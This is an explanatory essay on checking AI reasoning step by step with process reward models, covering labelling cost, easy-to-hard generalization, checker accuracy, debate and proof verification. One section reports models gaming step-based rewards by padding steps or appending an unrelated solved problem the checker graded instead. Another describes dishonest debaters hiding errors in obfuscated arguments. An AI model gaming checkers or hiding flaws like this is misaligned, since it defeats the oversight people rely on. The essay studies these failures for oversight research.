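A program can check most of the results behind METR's time horizons. As AI systems take on work that neither a program nor a person can judge as a whole, people may still be able to judge its steps. They could label steps from problems they understand, train a checker on those labels, and use it to check the steps of harder problems. A *process reward model* is a checker that scores each step of a solution for correctness. Checking steps can also catch faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, which Chapra and colleagues found to be fairly common.

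This plan rests on three premises:

1. Hard problems break into steps that people can label.
2. A checker trained on steps from easy problems stays accurate on steps from hard ones.
3. If every step passes, the whole solution is sound.

### Can people label the steps?

Experts can label the steps of hard proofs, but the work is slow. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems. Most of the problems were open-ended, such as those requiring a proof. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling and reviewing the 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution.

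They could also consult the official solutions, which wouldn't exist for an unsolved problem. The researchers had already removed some unsuitable solutions, including ones with a few long, dense steps. The three models each answered 80 problems, so about 40 of the 240 solutions didn't make it into the set.

One could split a dense step into smaller ones, but there may be far too many to supervise. *ProofGap* showed on a small scale that a single textbook sentence can stand for a substantial proof. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the general point that a computation can be short in a form an AI can judge but infeasibly long in a form a person can judge.

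Making steps smaller also doesn't remove a lookup shift, because a person may need to find a lot of information to label even a tiny step. To judge whether a proof may apply Lemma 4, they need to know what the lemma assumes, which may be stated thirty pages earlier. To judge whether an agent may delete a folder, they need to know which other programs use it.

### The case for training on easy problems

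Early results on the second premise were encouraging. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained process reward models on steps from levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They then used the models on solutions to levels 4 and 5, without any human labels for those problems.

They first used the checker in a weighted vote to choose among many attempts at the same problem. Each solution's vote is weighted by its score, which is the product of its step scores, and the answer with the largest total wins. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.1 each, while two give the answer 15 and score 0.6 each. The answer 12 would win a plain majority vote by 3 to 2, but 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.2 to 0.3.

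Weighted voting beat plain voting, and by a larger margin on the harder problems. With weighted voting over 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model trained only on easy problems solved 52.5% of the 500 test problems. Plain voting over 256 attempts solved at most 46.0%, using models of the same size that were also trained only on easy problems.

This shows that the checker was useful, but not that it was accurate, because it can improve a vote just by giving right answers higher scores on average than wrong ones. Sun and colleagues judged it mainly by such results rather than by how many steps it labelled correctly.

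The checker helped less with hard problems when used as a reward in reinforcement learning. The table gives results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Adding rewards for right answers to easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Adding the step checker and hard problems as well | 45.4% | 14.9% |

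The test set has about 260 hard problems, so the full method solved about seven more of them than imitation alone. Rewarding correct answers to easy problems already accounted for five of those seven.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found strong easy-to-hard generalization in models that answer questions rather than check solutions. They measured accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and without training, then calculated

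supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model gets 40% of hard questions right without training, 56% after training on easy ones and 60% after training on hard ones, training on easy questions gives 80% of the improvement that training on hard ones does. This share was usually between 70% and 100% on four sets of questions. One of these was GSM8K, where the easy problems took two or three steps and the hard ones six to eleven.

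A high percentage can correspond to a small gain. If training on hard questions adds only five points, recovering 80% of the gap means adding four. Hase and colleagues also suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge and skills the model already has from pretraining. In that case, the hard steps were missing only from the last stage of training, and we can't infer from the result what happens with steps that pretraining never covered.

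Training on easy problems also helps less as the difference in difficulty grows, as Hase and colleagues already suspected. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels and found that the benefit of training fell significantly as the training and test levels grew further apart. This was true in both directions, so training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 problems about small graphs, each with at most 14 nodes and edges combined. Every training method except ordinary fine-tuning also improved results on larger graphs, but accuracy still fell as the graphs grew.

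### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar steps

A checker may struggle because the question is new to it or because the solution takes an approach it hasn't seen. In *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. The main public sets of step labels cover only school and competition problems, with solutions from a few models. Other models may solve the same problem differently. On a puzzle about five numbers added in pairs, a large Qwen model set up equations, while a small one tried out numbers.

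The trained checker has 7 billion parameters and receives labelled examples before it judges a step. It was tested on ProcessBench, where a checker has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean 2ab / (a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker finds the first wrong step and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A checker with a = 30% and b = 90% scores only 45%, so approving nearly everything leads to a low score.

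| Examples the checker receives | Average of four sets | GSM8K (school problems) | Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 65.6 | 50.9 |
| Similar steps | 63.0 | 67.5 | 56.3 |
| Similar questions with solutions | 65.0 | 74.9 | 54.4 |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.6 | 57.3 |

Examples of similar questions raised the score by 5.1 points on average, and examples of similar steps raised it by 3.1. On Omni-MATH, similar steps helped more, adding 5.4 points compared with 3.5 from similar questions. So unfamiliar steps may hurt a checker's performance more on hard problems. This is an indirect measure, though, because examples could help even with familiar material. The unfamiliar steps in this study also come from models with a different style, so the gains don't measure how well a checker handles a lemma that is new to it.

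Zhu and colleagues' results for an older checker, trained on human labels for steps in MATH solutions, come closer to testing easy-to-hard generalization. On other MATH solutions, the checker found the first error in 48.0% of the flawed ones and accepted 90.1% of the sound ones. On Omni-MATH, which has harder problems, it found the first error in only 29.8% of flawed solutions but still accepted 86.3% of sound ones. The harder problems mainly made it miss more mistakes, as one would expect if a content shift had made wrong steps harder to recognize.

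### Stronger models make better-hidden mistakes

General-purpose models that act as checkers can fail in the opposite way. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models write solutions and judge each other's. Each checker wrote out its reasoning, then accepted or rejected the whole solution, and the researchers compared its verdict with whether the final answer was right. As problems got harder, the checkers accepted correct solutions less often, but their rate of rejecting wrong ones showed no clear trend.

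One reason is that these checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the checker's own answer is more likely to be wrong, which leads it to reject a correct solution. This kind of mistake appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. Difficulty may have affected the older checker in Zhu and colleagues' comparison differently because it scores steps without solving the problem first and because it had to find the exact wrong step.

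How well a checker caught errors depended much more on which model had made them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't just due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, whereas a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there.

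Suppose a model's solutions are right 80% of the time and a checker accepts 95% of the right ones. If the checker also rejects 68% of the wrong ones, about 8% of the solutions it accepts will be wrong. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, about 18% of the accepted solutions will be wrong, hardly better than the 20% without a checker.

A checker can therefore become less reliable even if the problems stay the same. People will probably use the strongest models on the hardest problems, so the checker will face both changes at once.

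### Checking olympiad proofs

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers on *Hard2Verify*, which combines hard problems with strong models, and most did poorly. In the table, the score for judging every step is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. Random guessing would score 50. The score for finding the first error is calculated as on ProcessBench.

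| Checker | Judging every step | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B (process reward model) | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Weak checkers failed because they approved almost every step. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones.

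Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 here. Harder steps are only one possible reason for the drop. The solutions also come from stronger models, more of the problems are open-ended, and a step counts as wrong if it lacks sufficient justification. A checker that judges every step must also reject any step that builds on an earlier mistake, even if the reasoning from that mistake is correct. It therefore has to keep track of earlier mistakes, so long solutions may cause lookup and history shifts for the checker as well as for the model that wrote them.

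Letting a checker reason longer helped. gpt-oss-120B's score for judging every step rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini and Claude check their own solutions. On nearly all problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that a checker may not have to be as capable as the model it checks. However, the comparison sets a low bar. If six of a solution's ten steps are correct, a checker that approves all ten judges six correctly. If it rejects one of the incorrect steps and approves the rest, it judges seven correctly, which is already more than the model wrote correctly.

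### Proof checking in 2026

Newer models are better at finding mistakes, and reorganizing the proof also helps. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as a series of self-contained blocks. Each block states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The model then checks the blocks one by one, taking any earlier results they cite as given.

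One olympiad solution showed early on that a set couldn't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but {1, −2} is a counterexample. Such a mistake is easy to miss when the two statements are far apart, and the rewritten version puts them side by side. The blocks also didn't get longer as the proofs did, so this method reduces both lookup and history shift for the checker.

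With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, the method found around 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*. Checking the original proofs directly found about as many, but the method with blocks flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong. The model did worse when it graded each original step in isolation than when it graded blocks, which suggests that it needs some context to judge a step well.

Research papers were harder for the method. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. After eight runs, the method still missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors. The papers' authors had missed these errors when they first posted their work, so human labels for such steps would also be unreliable.

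The researchers then tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level statements, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With blocks, a single run found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections matched one the referees had raised. Without blocks, it found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched. The difference of about three errors could easily be due to chance.

None of this directly tests a checker trained on easy steps. The GPT models had no extra training for the task, and we don't know how many difficult proofs were in their original training data.

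### When every remaining step is right

Suppose someone wants to show that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward. They calculate the formula's value for n = 0 to 39 and find that all 40 results are prime. Every calculation is right, but the claim is false because n = 40, which they didn't check, gives 1,681, or 41 × 41.

A checker can't reject a step that the solution leaves out. It can reject the conclusion drawn from the other steps, but only if it checks whether those steps cover everything. In one *Hard2Verify* solution, Claude Sonnet 4 left out the case in which a certain whole number is even. The mathematicians noticed, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open-weight checker, accepted the step. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar error on DeepRD when it overlooked an edge and then explored the rest correctly.

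A choice shift can undermine the premise that a solution is sound if every step passes. A hard problem offers more options, and a model can leave out the one that matters while handling all the others correctly. Agents can make the same mistake. If a customer asks a company to delete their data and the agent deletes it from three of the four databases, each deletion is correct but the request is incomplete.

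One remedy is to check for completeness separately. In Barkallah and colleagues' format, a block whose claim covers all whole numbers but whose argument covers only odd ones should fail, because its conclusion doesn't follow. In their test with GPT-5.5, they also had the model check whether the proof addressed the assigned problem. But checking for completeness requires knowing what a complete solution has to include, which is clear for odd and even numbers but less clear for a company's databases.

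### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *debate*, a proposed method of oversight, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The person doesn't have to follow every step, because the honest side can point out where the other side's argument goes wrong.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found a serious weakness in this method when they tested it with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Each step looks plausible by itself, and the honest debater may know the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this *obfuscated arguments* problem, and they thought it could also limit *iterated amplification*, a method that answers hard questions by combining answers to easier ones.

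A checker that examines every step can have a similar problem, even if nobody is being dishonest. Suppose it accepts 99% of correct steps and rejects 80% of wrong ones, slightly better than GPT-5's score on *Hard2Verify*. In a sound argument with 1,000 steps, it will object to 10 steps on average. If one step is wrong, the average rises to 10.8. Someone who sees only the number of objections could hardly tell the two arguments apart. Requiring every step to pass doesn't help, because nearly every sound argument of this length would fail.

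A flaw can also be spread across many steps. Suppose each of 300 steps replaces a quantity with an estimate that is 0.4% too high. Each estimate is accurate to the nearest percent, so a person could reasonably label every step "close enough". But the errors multiply, and since 1.004³⁰⁰ is about 3.3, the final result is more than three times too large. Neither this example nor the one with 1,000 steps needs any unfamiliar steps, so training the checker on harder problems wouldn't by itself fix this.

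### When the model decides what counts as a step

Using a checker's scores to train a model can change the steps that the model writes. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried several ways of using such scores in reinforcement learning. One of them was

reward = 0.4 · k / n + 0.6 · y

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number the checker marks correct, and y is 1 if the checker accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise.

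A model can increase this reward by splitting easy work into more steps. With two wrong steps out of 19, k/n is 17/19, or 89%. With two wrong steps out of 39, it is 95%, although the reasoning is no better. The model learned to do this. In the researchers' example, a problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions stretched over several steps.

Another formula had the opposite effect. It divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so the model wrote its entire solution as one step. When the researchers set no rules for the format, the model began adding an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The checker graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on real tests fell to nearly zero.

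Step inflation can also weaken the checker. With one training method, solutions kept getting longer, and the checker marked only a few steps as wrong because it judged such long texts poorly. This may be a history shift that the training created, since the individual steps had become easier.

Rahman and colleagues got stable training by enforcing a strict format and rewarding only the checker's final verdict, which it gave after explaining its judgment of each step. The resulting model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, while one trained with the known correct answers averaged 43.9%. Fixed rules like these block the tricks the researchers had seen, but a more capable model might find others.

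### What easy-step supervision has in its favour

Developers can start a checker on easy problems and then retrain it on the mistakes of the model it oversees, an approach similar to DAgger. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write errors that deceive the checker while the checker learns to detect them, without people labeling any steps. A problem-solving model was 3.4 percentage points more accurate with this checker than with the best existing process reward model, and 5.3 points more accurate on tasks unlike the training data.

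Rahman and colleagues also generated labels without human annotators by having Qwen3-32B judge each step 16 times and taking the majority verdict. These verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for single judgments. A checker trained on such labels for problems of mixed difficulty scored 72.0 on GSM8K and 65.7 on Omni-MATH, while the older checker, trained on human labels for MATH, scored 68.2 and 44.3. The newer checker is twice as large, but its much smaller drop suggests that training on harder steps can prevent much of the decline on harder problems.

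The disadvantage is that people no longer supervise the hard steps directly. As with self-training on addition, a mistake that all the judgments share ends up in the training data.

In mathematics, Lean avoids this problem, even for unfamiliar steps, and it doesn't accept a proof with a missing case. Barkallah and colleagues note that translating research mathematics into a language like Lean can take experts months or years, even with help from AI. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with Lean versions, so this obstacle is getting smaller. People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. Lean also can't help with many tasks, such as deciding whether an agent should send a particular email.

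Supervising easy steps can also be worthwhile even if it's imperfect. If nobody knows the right answer to a hard problem, training can't reward correct answers, and the alternative to supervising steps may be a checker that judges only the whole solution. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with such a checker averaged 33.5% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when the checker first explained its judgment of each step.

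How accurate a checker has to be depends on what people use it for. To help choose the best of many solutions, it only has to favour good ones slightly, as in Sun and colleagues' weighted votes. An agent that makes payments without a person watching needs a more accurate checker, because one that rejects 80% of wrong steps would still let through one bad payment in five.
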